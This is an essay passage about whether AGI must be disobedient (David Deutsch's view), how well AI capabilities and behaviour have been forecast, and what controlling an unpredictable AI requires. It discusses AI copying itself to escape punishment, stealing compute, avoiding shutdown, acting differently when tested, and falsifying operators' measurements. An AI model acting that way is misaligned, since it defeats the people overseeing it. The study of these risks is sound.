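Deutsch's main example is chess. The possible continuations from any position form a tree that is finite but far too large for a program to search completely. He says every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to branches likely to lead to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. An AGI could learn to win at chess too, but it could also refuse to play, decide halfway through a game to look for the most interesting continuation, or invent a new game. A chess program cannot consider any of these options, and Deutsch thinks this is why it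 plays well.

This contrast worked better before language models, which can play chess, decline to play, or suggest changes to the rules. Deutsch would not be impressed, because he cares about where a refusal comes from. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" and not about turning prompts into output. A model that declines to play only because its developers trained it to decline is still doing what they wanted.

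That makes disobedience very hard to test for. Deutsch jokes about a school that makes disobedience a compulsory subject and gives extra credit to pupils who skip the exam. He concludes that testing may even make it harder to create an AGI. This doesn't help a regulator who has to decide whether a particular system is an AGI.

His first premise also excludes some systems that other people would call AGI. Most accountants rarely need a new explanation, so a machine could do nearly all paid office work, and transform the economy, without being an AGI in Deutsch's sense. His argument would not show that such a machine had to be disobedient.

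It is also doubtful that creating new knowledge means having "no specifiable functionality". In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview for the Dutch research organisation TNO, Deutsch says nobody can specify an AGI's behaviour beforehand, because anyone who could would already have the answer. But people can often specify what would count as an answer without having one. For example, a customer can order a bridge that carries 40 tonnes, costs less than a given sum and lasts a century, and leave the engineers to invent the design.

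Deutsch's claim is more convincing for explanations. Nobody could write a complete test in advance for a better theory of gravity than Einstein's, because physicists would have to study the theory, argue about it and work out which experiments might refute it. Some of the best theories have also changed what people thought needed explaining, so a fixed test written before such a theory appeared might have rejected it.

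### AGIs as people

Deutsch expects AGIs to be people in the moral sense and thinks that making one would be more like raising a child than writing other software. In his view, developers who built an AGI that could not help playing chess would wrong it, just as parents would wrong a child by raising it to be incapable of choosing its own path in life. He accepts that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are", and that some would be criminals. But he sees no reason why AGIs that grew up free in a society of mostly decent citizens would generally turn against that society. To avoid a robot apocalypse, he proposes giving AGIs full human rights and the same membership of the culture as everyone else.

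This plan for preparing includes specific ways to punish an AGI. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that people could not credibly punish a robot, because its software can be copied and is in effect immortal. Deutsch replies that a running copy needs hardware, so an AGI that copied itself would have to share its possessions with the copy. Courts could therefore fine an AGI and reduce its access to physical resources. He compares an AGI that makes a backup to escape punishment to a gangster boss who lets his minions take the blame, and says the law already has ways to deal with such bosses.

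Fines would work on an AGI that paid for its computing power, but would be much less effective against one that stole it by breaking into other people's computers.

Deutsch gives a similar answer to worries about huge numbers of copies. In the podcast, Sana's founder, Joel Hellermark, asks whether a billion minds as good as Deutsch's would be a massive advantage for humanity. Deutsch thinks having two might be one, but he argues that exact copies would compete for the same job, whereas people are economically valuable because they differ. He also expects that an AGI would own the computer it ran on and would rarely want to clone itself. These answers assume that society has already granted AGIs their rights. A company that owned both the AGI and the hardware could make the copies even if the AGI objected, and could give each one a different task.

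Deutsch also denies that AGIs would be beyond human understanding. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any universal computer can carry out the computations of any other. Human brains can therefore think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalise. If he is right, no AGI could be as far beyond human understanding as people are beyond the understanding of Vinge's goldfish, and human understanding has no permanent upper limit.

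The argument is a plausible answer to the claim that people could never understand some ideas, but it is less reassuring about the near term. A person who would need a century to follow an AGI's reasoning has no practical defence against a plan the AGI can carry out in an afternoon. Deutsch says in the podcast that people can have fast computers too, but a faster computer does not make a person read faster, and he does not say how soon technology would close the gap. He does point out that speed has limited value in some work. Astronomers who need three years of data from a satellite have to wait three years, however fast they think.

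Deutsch's comparison of AGIs with children also has a gap. Children inherit social instincts that evolved over a very long time, and most of them care what other people feel before anyone teaches them ethics. A program might learn to create excellent explanations without having anything comparable. A mind can know what people consider wrong and not care, so an AGI could lack this concern even if, as Deutsch would say, it acquired moral knowledge by guessing and criticising, like any other knowledge.

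Deutsch has not become more worried since. According to the description of a February 2026 interview, *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* (2026), he thinks AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans, a view that puzzled the interviewer.

Deutsch recommends ordinary control for today's AI. In the TNO interview he compares self-driving cars to guide dogs, which judge traffic better than people would because they are more dedicated to the task. He says AI needs proper supervision, especially at first, and that people should step in immediately when it makes errors. He considers its risks comparable to those of other new technologies, and recalls that a Member of Parliament was killed when the steam locomotive was first shown to the public. His approach depends on people being able to tell an AI, which they should supervise closely, from an AGI, which they should set free.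 If they mistook an AGI for an AI, they would enslave a person, while the opposite mistake would give legal independence to a faulty machine.

### Creative people who follow instructions

Capability and disobedience are different properties, and each can occur without the other. A jammed printer doesn't do what its user tells it to, but it creates no knowledge. The physicists at Los Alamos during the Second World War invented a great deal of new physics and engineering while pursuing a goal the American government had set. They were all able to refuse, and one of them, Joseph Rotblat, left in 1944 on grounds of conscience, but most of the others stayed.

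Deutsch's argument shows at most that an AGI must be *able* to think of disobeying. It does not follow that it will disobey, or that nobody can restrict what it does. Crime novelists imagine murders for a living, and nobody could prove in advance which murders a novelist will never imagine, but this does not make novelists likely to kill anyone.

Deutsch also treats obedience as possible. He lists "mentally warped (or enslaved) AGIs" among the weapons that enemies of civilisation might use, so he must think that somebody could enslave one. His account of prehistory implies that creative minds have been made to obey on a vast scale. He believes that early humans were fully capable of creative thought, but that for hundreds of thousands of years their cultures trained nearly all of them to be incapable of departing from tradition.

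He objects that this was cruel and made people bad at solving unexpected problems, and he argues that the more someone forces a mind's creativity into a single channel, the worse it copes with such problems. He is probably partly right, but the size of the effect matters. A prehistoric tribe that suppressed every new idea is an extreme case. A hospital, by contrast, lets its researchers think whatever they like about a disease but forbids them to try a new drug on patients without permission. The rule slows them down somewhat, but they still discover new treatments.

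So a developer might aim for an AGI that is free to consider any idea but has to ask before acting on some of them. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that a very capable system would do this. If an AGI were a person, the arrangement might also be unjust unless it resembled the rules that people accept at work. But Wiener's remark that "complete" subservience and complete intelligence do not go together doesn't rule out combining lesser degrees of both.

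Besides courts and contracts, societies have tools for dealing with unpredictable people. Employers split responsibilities so that no one person can empty the company's bank account, and they buy insurance against their employees' mistakes. An insurer does not need to know which employee will make a mistake, or how, because it has records of claims from many thousands of similar firms.

These tools would need to change for AGI. The first insurer to cover one would have no claims history. Human employees also tend to make different mistakes at different times, while a million copies of one program might all make the same mistake on the same day, and no insurer could spread that risk. Floods similarly damage many houses at once, so insurers limit how much they cover in one area. Limiting how many businesses depend on the same AGI would be a similar precaution.

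### Quantum gravity and new mathematics

Deutsch discussed AGI with Altman on 24 September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it* quotes Altman's proposed test, in which a future language model, GPT-8, works out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity. The model can also tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it was thinking about and why it decided to work on them, though its output still looks like a language model's. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

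In Sana's podcast, which came out the same month, Deutsch called the direction of language models "almost the opposite" of that of AGI. When Hellermark asked what a sign of AGI would look like, Deutsch said it would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is, so that programmers could then write it, rather than anything in a machine.

The two answers are compatible, because people can recognise something without knowing how to make it. Deutsch wrote in 2019 that we would know an AGI when we saw one but that this would not help us to create it. However, if GPT-8 passed Altman's test after the same kind of training as earlier models, developers would have made an AGI without the theory Deutsch considers necessary.

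Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without mastering many other subjects, so it might not be general. This matters less on Deutsch's view, because anything that can create one genuine explanation has the capacity to create all of them. The objection is stronger if AGI means doing most kinds of work well.

The model's story might be a problem too, because a language model has learned from many accounts of how scientists made their discoveries and could write a convincing one whether or not it was true. Developers would need to compare the story with records of the model's work. They would also need to know who chose the problem. If an OpenAI employee had asked the model to solve quantum gravity, it would have worked on the problem because somebody asked. But many doctoral students also work on topics that someone else gave them, and people don't conclude from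 this that the students cannot think.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has a similar standard. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as saying in January 2026 that an AGI would have to be able to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, and that systems of the time were nowhere near it. He did not count solving Erdős problems, the open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, no matter how many an AI solved. He put AGI five to ten years away, and a few months later said about 2030. Hassabis requires the highest levels of human creativity but does not mention disobedience in that passage, so one can accept Deutsch's view that AGI must be creative without accepting that it must be disobedient.

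Mathematics is now the strongest challenge to Deutsch's view. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of Why* discussed recent "AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics". Developers train the language models behind such work to meet measurable objectives, such as getting the right answer to a problem. Deutsch said in 2019 that developers would have to drop this technique to create an AGI.

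Deutsch can still exclude some of these results. When a mathematician supplies a conjecture and a machine finds a proof, the goal is fixed and another program may be able to check the answer, much as in chess. He puts mental arithmetic in this category and calls it mindless. He told TNO that an AI that finds a new antibiotic is probably matching the properties of chemicals with those of bacteria, and that this is not really explanatory knowledge.

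But he cannot dismiss a result merely because it is mathematical. In Naval's *Deutsch Files III* he says that people create knowledge about mathematics and physics in the same way, by conjecture, and that only the subject matter differs. If a machine's proof introduced a new concept, and mathematicians adopted it because it explained why several older theorems were true, it would be explanatory knowledge by ordinary standards.

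Deutsch could also reply that programmers had put the knowledge in beforehand, perhaps without meaning to, as he did when TNO's interviewer mentioned AI systems that find regularities in complex patterns. This is hard to believe of a concept that no programmer had thought of. Even if the concept was implicit in the text the model had learned from, that would not show that the model lacked creativity, since Einstein had also read a lot of physics. If the model had developed the concept while working on a problem that its users had set, it would be both creative and obedient.

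## How well AI capabilities and behaviour have been forecast

Developers and forecasters have made predictions about AI systems for years, and many can now be checked. The results show how well people can predict systems that nobody programmed line by line, though not systems more capable than any human.

The accuracy of AI forecasts has depended on what was being predicted. Developers have accurately predicted a model's training loss from much smaller models, but have had mixed success with test scores. A forecast based on the best-known trend for the pace of progress was too low by a factor of nearly four after one year. Forecasts of behaviour are newer. Researchers can often estimate how frequently a known kind of misbehaviour will occur, but not which new kinds will appear.

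### Training loss

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. If the model gave a probability of *p* to the piece of text that came next, its loss on that piece is −log₂ *p* bits. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for one eighth. The model's overall loss is the average over a large amount of text.

A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the resources used in training. For GPT-4, OpenAI used

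L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the amount of computation, or "compute", that goes into training. Developers estimate a, b and c from small models. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute they used, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.

Suppose three models have losses of 3, 2 and 1.5 bits, and each used 100 times as much compute as the one before. The loss fell by 1 bit and then by 0.5, so the formula predicts that it will fall by another 0.25, to 1.25 bits, for a fourth model that uses 100 times as much compute as the third. The developer can calculate this before paying to train the fourth model.

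OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI used the formula to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. The prediction was very accurate, although the report shows this only in a graph and gives no figure for the error. Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret.

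A model's loss is a poor guide to what it can do for its users. GPT-4 scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10%. The GPT-4 Technical Report contains no advance forecast of that improvement.

### Test scores and sudden abilities

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, and recorded the predictions before GPT-4's training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The predictions were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

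Other scores went against the trend. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a gamble was a good decision, even when a sensible bet happened to lose. GPT-4 did very well at this, although larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones and anyone extrapolating would have expected it to do badly.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities can't be forecast by extrapolating from smaller models. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. If every small model scores zero on a task, researchers can't tell from those scores when a larger one will succeed.

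In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model passes only if it gets all ten right. If it gets each step right with probability 0.8, it passes with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. With an accuracy of 0.9 per step, its pass rate is 0.35, and with 0.99 it is 0.90. The second improvement in accuracy is slightly smaller than the first but adds more than twice as much to the pass rate. Steady progress on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden new ability to a researcher who measures only the pass rate.

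This makes forecasting easier, but the jump still matters. Someone who needs a working program, or fears a successful cyberattack, cares about the whole task. The forecaster also has to know the steps and find a way to score them. OpenAI avoided this problem on HumanEval by letting smaller models attempt each problem many times, since one success in 500 attempts is more informative than a score of zero. But very low pass rates are hard to measure, so OpenAI left out the hardest problems, which are often the ones a safety team most wants to know about.

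Another reason multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast is that the forecaster has to predict the probabilities a model will give to the wrong options as well as the right one. A model might raise the probability of the right option from 0.30 to 0.40 and still go from a right answer to a wrong one if it also raises that of a wrong option from 0.25 to 0.45. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) expresses the hope that researchers will design tests whose scores follow scale more predictably.

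Better scoring has not removed every jump in ability. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, some remain when researchers train the same model repeatedly from different random starting points. The resulting models can split into a group with the ability and a group without it, though their average performance may rise gradually with model size. A developer who can afford only one very large training run might therefore know the odds of a new ability but not whether the model will have it.

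### The pace of progress

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, calculated it as follows:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a particular kind of script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.
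2. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and estimated the rest.
3. They had each AI agent attempt each task about eight times.
4. For each agent, they fitted the curve *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*. The agent's 50% time horizon is *h*, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

If *h* is 60 minutes and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, a 50% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task.

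The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Over the following year, horizons grew faster than this trend predicted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. In February 2026, 346 days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. At 207 days per doubling, the horizon should have doubled 1.67 times, to about 3.2 hours, but METR measured about 12 hours. The forecast was too low even though it used some later data, since the 207-day figure includes o3, which came out after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

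A forecast based on a more recent trend would have been more accurate. The forecasts in the table all start from 60 minutes and differ only in doubling time.

| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Horizon predicted for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.2 hours |
| 2024 models only, in the same paper | 143 days | 5.4 hours |
| 2024 onwards, as METR estimated in January 2026 | 89 days | 15 hours |

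Forecasters could not have used the trend in the last row in February 2025, because METR fitted it late that year. But Kwa and colleagues had noticed that progress might be speeding up, and that o3 was above the long-run trend. Forecasters had to decide whether a few recent models showed a lasting change, and the cautious answer, that they didn't, turned out to be wrong.

METR also changed its method in January 2026, increasing its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated how long the others would take. The change cut its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. But it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon only from 56 to 60 minutes, so it explains little of the gap between the forecast and the result.

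The measurement for Opus 4.6 is less certain. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to about a quarter. The 12-hour figure already includes this correction. METR (2026) found that another reasonable choice, leaving out the tasks it had made public, cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. Correcting errors in the estimated task lengths might lower the figure by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

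So the forecast was probably too low by a factor of two to four. Only pessimistic assumptions about several of these problems at once would bring 12 hours down to 3.2.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people. It doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for 12 hours or replace a person for a day and a half. METR's regularly updated tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the human times come from people new to the project, like freelancers or new employees. When Kwa and colleagues compared such contractors with the maintainers of METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. If that ratio held more widely, a 12-hour task would take someone who knew the code between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours. AI agents also do worse on messy tasks, where nobody has specified exactly what counts as success.

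The horizon also doesn't predict which tasks an agent will complete. GPT-5's horizon was between two and four hours, depending on the task suite. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew the horizon would still need to test the agent on the job in question.

METR's measure is running out of hard tasks, and since May 2026 its tracker has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The trend may well continue beyond that point, but this set of tasks can't show whether it does. The paper's longer forecast goes far past 16 hours, with a simple extrapolation reaching one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6's 12 hours instead gives a date around April 2028 if the doubling time is 207 days,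 or January 2027 if it is 89 days.

Other forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. In a forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute, AI was expected to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but it scored 33%. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes in detail how AI might reach superintelligence within a few years. When the group later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measures it had quantified was roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted.

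These errors are large for a company planning next year's staffing, but they matter less for deciding whether to prepare for much more capable systems at all, since even the forecasts that were too low predicted rapid improvement.

### Behaviour

A developer might test a model on a thousand requests and release it to people who send it billions. If one request in a million gets the model to explain how to make a poison gas, the test will almost certainly miss it, but somebody will eventually send one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast these failures from small tests.

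A model can respond differently to the same request each time, so it may refuse 999 times and comply on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They measured this for every request in a test, then extrapolated from the ten highest values to the highest they would expect among many more requests.

The extrapolation assumes that −ln *p*, where *p* is the elicitation probability of the riskiest request, shrinks as a power of the number of requests. Suppose *p* is about 0.03% for the riskiest of 100 requests (−ln *p* = 8) and 1.8% for the riskiest of 1,000 (−ln *p* = 4). Multiplying the number of requests by ten has halved −ln *p*, so *p* should be 14% for the riskiest of 10,000 (−ln *p* = 2) and 37% for the riskiest of 100,000 (−ln *p* = 1). Extrapolating from a test that found nothing worse than 1.8% would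 therefore have given good warning of a serious problem.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the settings they tested, the figure was 72%. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more, though mostly where the true probability was tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that gave no special weight to the extreme cases.

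They also forecast whether a model would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the standing instructions that a business might give the model, such as to act as a health assistant. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by only 0.05 on average. But the model was choosing between two written answers to an invented scenario, and it might act differently if it could really copy itself.

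Like an insurer's forecast, this kind of outcome prediction is useful even though nobody knows which request will cause the failure. But the method works only on existing models, and only for behaviour that somebody has thought to test for. It also assumes that later requests will resemble the test requests. Attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and an AI agent that could tell it was being tested might behave differently afterwards.

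An AI's mistakes are also easier to anticipate when they are consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides errors into bias and variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias, and someone who had seen it fail once could predict its next mistake. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, because its answers average 10. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

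Researchers tested several models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and two from OpenAI, on science questions, programming and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The models' errors became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent and about equally accurate.

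Model size had a mixed effect on how consistent errors were. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The larger models also made fewer errors overall, so a larger share of inconsistent errors did not necessarily mean a larger number.

Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Individual failures would then be harder to foresee, but some would be easier to deal with. For example, an operator could run a system several times and compare the outputs, which works well against random errors but not against consistent ones. The findings are less reassuring about an agent that pursues a harmful goal only occasionally, because a system that made 99 random mistakes and one deliberate one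 could still score as highly incoherent. The experiments also needed tasks with a known right answer, and much of the work people would give an AGI doesn't have one.

### When AI does the research

The trends above come from a period when people did most AI research. If AI took over much of that work, improvements in AI would lead to further improvements, and past rates of progress might be a poor guide to future ones. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that whether it would follow depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than new improvements become harder to find.

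They ask when progress would keep accelerating with no increase in human researchers or compute. To estimate this, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation has three parts:

1. Algorithms have become more efficient at about the same rate as research effort has grown. Both have roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort has gone with about 1% more efficiency.
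2. With compute held constant, gaining one point on the index requires algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient.
3. So each extra point has to raise research productivity by about 15% for the next point to arrive just as quickly. If it raises productivity by more than that, progress accelerates.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimated how much each point has raised productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's staff reported that a recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. If that entire gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 16 successive increases of 9% multiply to about fourfold. The researchers think the fourfold figure is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per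 point.

By this estimate, AI progress is not yet accelerating on its own, but the estimate is very rough because companies publish almost nothing about how much they spend on running AI researchers. The value of a point also seems to be rising, so the average over the past 16 points could be below the threshold even if the latest point was close to it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI systems writing code internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

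Acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total only to about 50, because the other process still uses 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. A shortage of compute for experiments could also end one. Forecasts would be too low if they were based on the trend before the spurt, and too high if they were based on the trend during it.

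They also think acceleration is more likely at first in work that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. METR's tasks are mostly of this kind and are scored automatically. METR's trend could therefore rise sharply while AI improved much more slowly at running a company or caring for patients, and a forecaster who relied on the trend would be wrong about those jobs.

If an AI invented a new training method, loss forecasts would probably lose the least accuracy, because developers could train small models with the method and fit a new scaling law before building a large one. This would work less well for improvements that help mainly at large scale, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that much past progress came from such improvements. Developers could also measure a new model's elicitation probabilities before releasing it, whether a person or an AI had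 designed it.

Forecasts of how fast AI will improve can't be tested at small scale. Forecasters can detect a change in the trend only by measuring new systems, and METR needs at least a week or two to evaluate each one. If time horizons double every 89 days, the best systems' horizons grow about fourfold in six months, so a plan based on six-month-old measurements is well out of date.

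## What control means and how much prediction it needs

People will get some of their forecasts about AI wrong, so it matters whether they can control a system that acts in ways they did not foresee. In his chapter for *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre asks how anyone could meaningfully control something they cannot understand or predict. But the usual definitions of control don't mention prediction. Even Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, which aims to show that nobody could control AGI in the long term, defines control only as one system's ability to influence another to bring about desired states.

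*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Being able to command a machine does not guarantee this, just as a great harvest does not feed a farmer who cannot cook. By this definition, people could keep control of the things they care about, such as their food supply, without directly controlling every AI system. They could also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupted food deliveries badly enough. The argument about AGI concerns control in the narrower sense, which is people's ability to direct, correct or stop a system.

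### Telling a car to stop

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when a passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet, and pulls in at the next rest stop |
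| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger could benefit from a workout |

He thinks an AI under explicit control, at one end of this scale, carries out foolish and malicious orders along with sensible ones. An AI under delegated control, at the other end, may keep people safe, but they are no longer in charge. He concludes that "neither option provides control and safety".

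In a LessWrong summary of Yampolskiy's paper, von Wendt and Ellen describe the remaining two types, implicit and aligned control, as intermediates that trade control off against safety "without guaranteeing either". One reader replied that this addresses two extreme cases and dismisses everything in between, without supporting the claim that nothing in between can work. The reader is right about the logic, because the failure of both extremes doesn't show that every intermediate fails. Taxi passengers use implicit control every day. When they ask to stop, they are glad if the driver waits until after the junction.

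Yampolskiy could reply that a comfortable compromise isn't a guarantee. He holds that where human survival is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". Taken literally, this can't be right, because a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is much better than a one-in-ten chance. But small risks add up over time. A system with a 1% chance of a fatal failure each year has a 63% chance of at least one within a century.

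The conflict between control and safety is also partly a conflict between people. ChatGPT refuses to help a user mix a poison. Aguirre points out that other software doesn't refuse its user's explicit requests. The user lacks explicit control, but the company that trained the model to refuse got what it wanted. Chin and colleagues stress that it makes little sense to ask whether "we" are in control without saying who is meant and at what level.

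Yampolskiy's case against delegated control also has a gap, since an adviser that shares our values can still be useful if it knows more than we do. Yudkowsky once proposed that a superintelligence should do what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster". As von Wendt and Ellen summarize the objection, such an adviser would need different values from ours, because one with the same values would not be very useful. But patients consult doctors who share their wish to get better, because the doctors know more about medicine.

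All of this concerns the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Yampolskiy leaves easier cases for later work because he argues that anyone who solved the hardest one could handle the rest. That may be true, but we could infer very little about the easier cases from a failure to solve the hardest one.

### What a thermostat needs to know

A thermostat controls a room's temperature without forecasting the weather. A thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. If a cold front arrives or a child leaves the window open, the room cools slightly and the heating comes on. This is feedback, in which a device measures the result, compares it with a target and acts on the difference. People can therefore control some things that they cannot predict.

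Feedback needs a little knowledge. Whoever installs a thermostat has to know that the heating warms the room, because a thermostat wired the wrong way round would make a cold room colder. Von Wendt and Ellen cite the good regulator theorem from control theory, that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", and object that people can't model a superintelligence. But a "model" in the theorem can be very crude. The regulator's responses only have to correspond in a regular way to the states of the system that matter. A room contains roughly 10^27 molecules of air, but a thermostat can control its temperature by distinguishing only "too cold" from "warm enough".

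Chin and colleagues divide a control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and any of them can fail. A thermostat mounted above a radiator measures the wrong temperature, and a two-kilowatt heater can't warm a house that is losing three kilowatts. Delay also causes trouble. When hot water takes ten seconds to reach a shower, an impatient person keeps turning the tap and gets scalded. Wiener feared this kind of delay in people's control of fast machines.

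A more serious limitation is that feedback corrects errors only after they have begun. That is acceptable when a room is a degree too cold, but useless if the first error kills everyone. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control, which aims to prevent failures, from oversight, which often aims to detect and remedy them. When people can predict very little about a system, remedying its failures is easier than preventing them, so they have good reason to keep its early mistakes small and reversible.

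The weather also does not work against the thermostat. An AGI whose goals conflicted with its operators' goals could try to change what they measured so that everything looked normal. The premise about control, like the one about preparation, is therefore more plausible if it covers only capable adversaries.

### Ashby's law

In the 1950s the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby worked out a limit on what feedback, or any other kind of control, can achieve. Suppose the wind can push a boat off course by any whole number of metres from 0 to 7, which makes eight possible disturbances. The crew have two possible responses, doing nothing or pulling the boat back by exactly 4 metres. Their best policy is to pull the boat back after pushes of 4 to 7 metres and otherwise do nothing. The boat then ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres off course, which makes four possible outcomes.

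No policy could reduce the number of outcomes below four. With eight pushes and two responses, the crew must use one response for at least four pushes. Each response moves the boat by a fixed amount, so those four pushes lead to four different outcomes. In general, if there are *D* disturbances and *R* responses, and different disturbances met with the same response lead to different outcomes, at least *D*/*R* outcomes remain. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities.

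The crew can do better by adding responses. If they could pull the boat back by 0, 2, 4 or 6 metres, it would always end up 0 or 1 metre off course. They can also reduce the number of disturbances. If a harbour wall blocked any push of more than 1 metre, they would get the same result by doing nothing. Likewise, a company might let an AI agent draft payments but not make them. The company would then have fewer situations to deal with, though the agent would also be less useful.

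Keep the Future Human applies the law to superintelligence, putting it roughly as a requirement that a control system have as many knobs and dials as the system it controls has degrees of freedom. A superintelligence could do vastly more things than people have responses to. Under the law, this limits how tightly people can control the outcome, but they may not need very tight control. If any position within 3 metres of the course is safe, the crew's two original responses are enough, however many other things the wind does to the sails.

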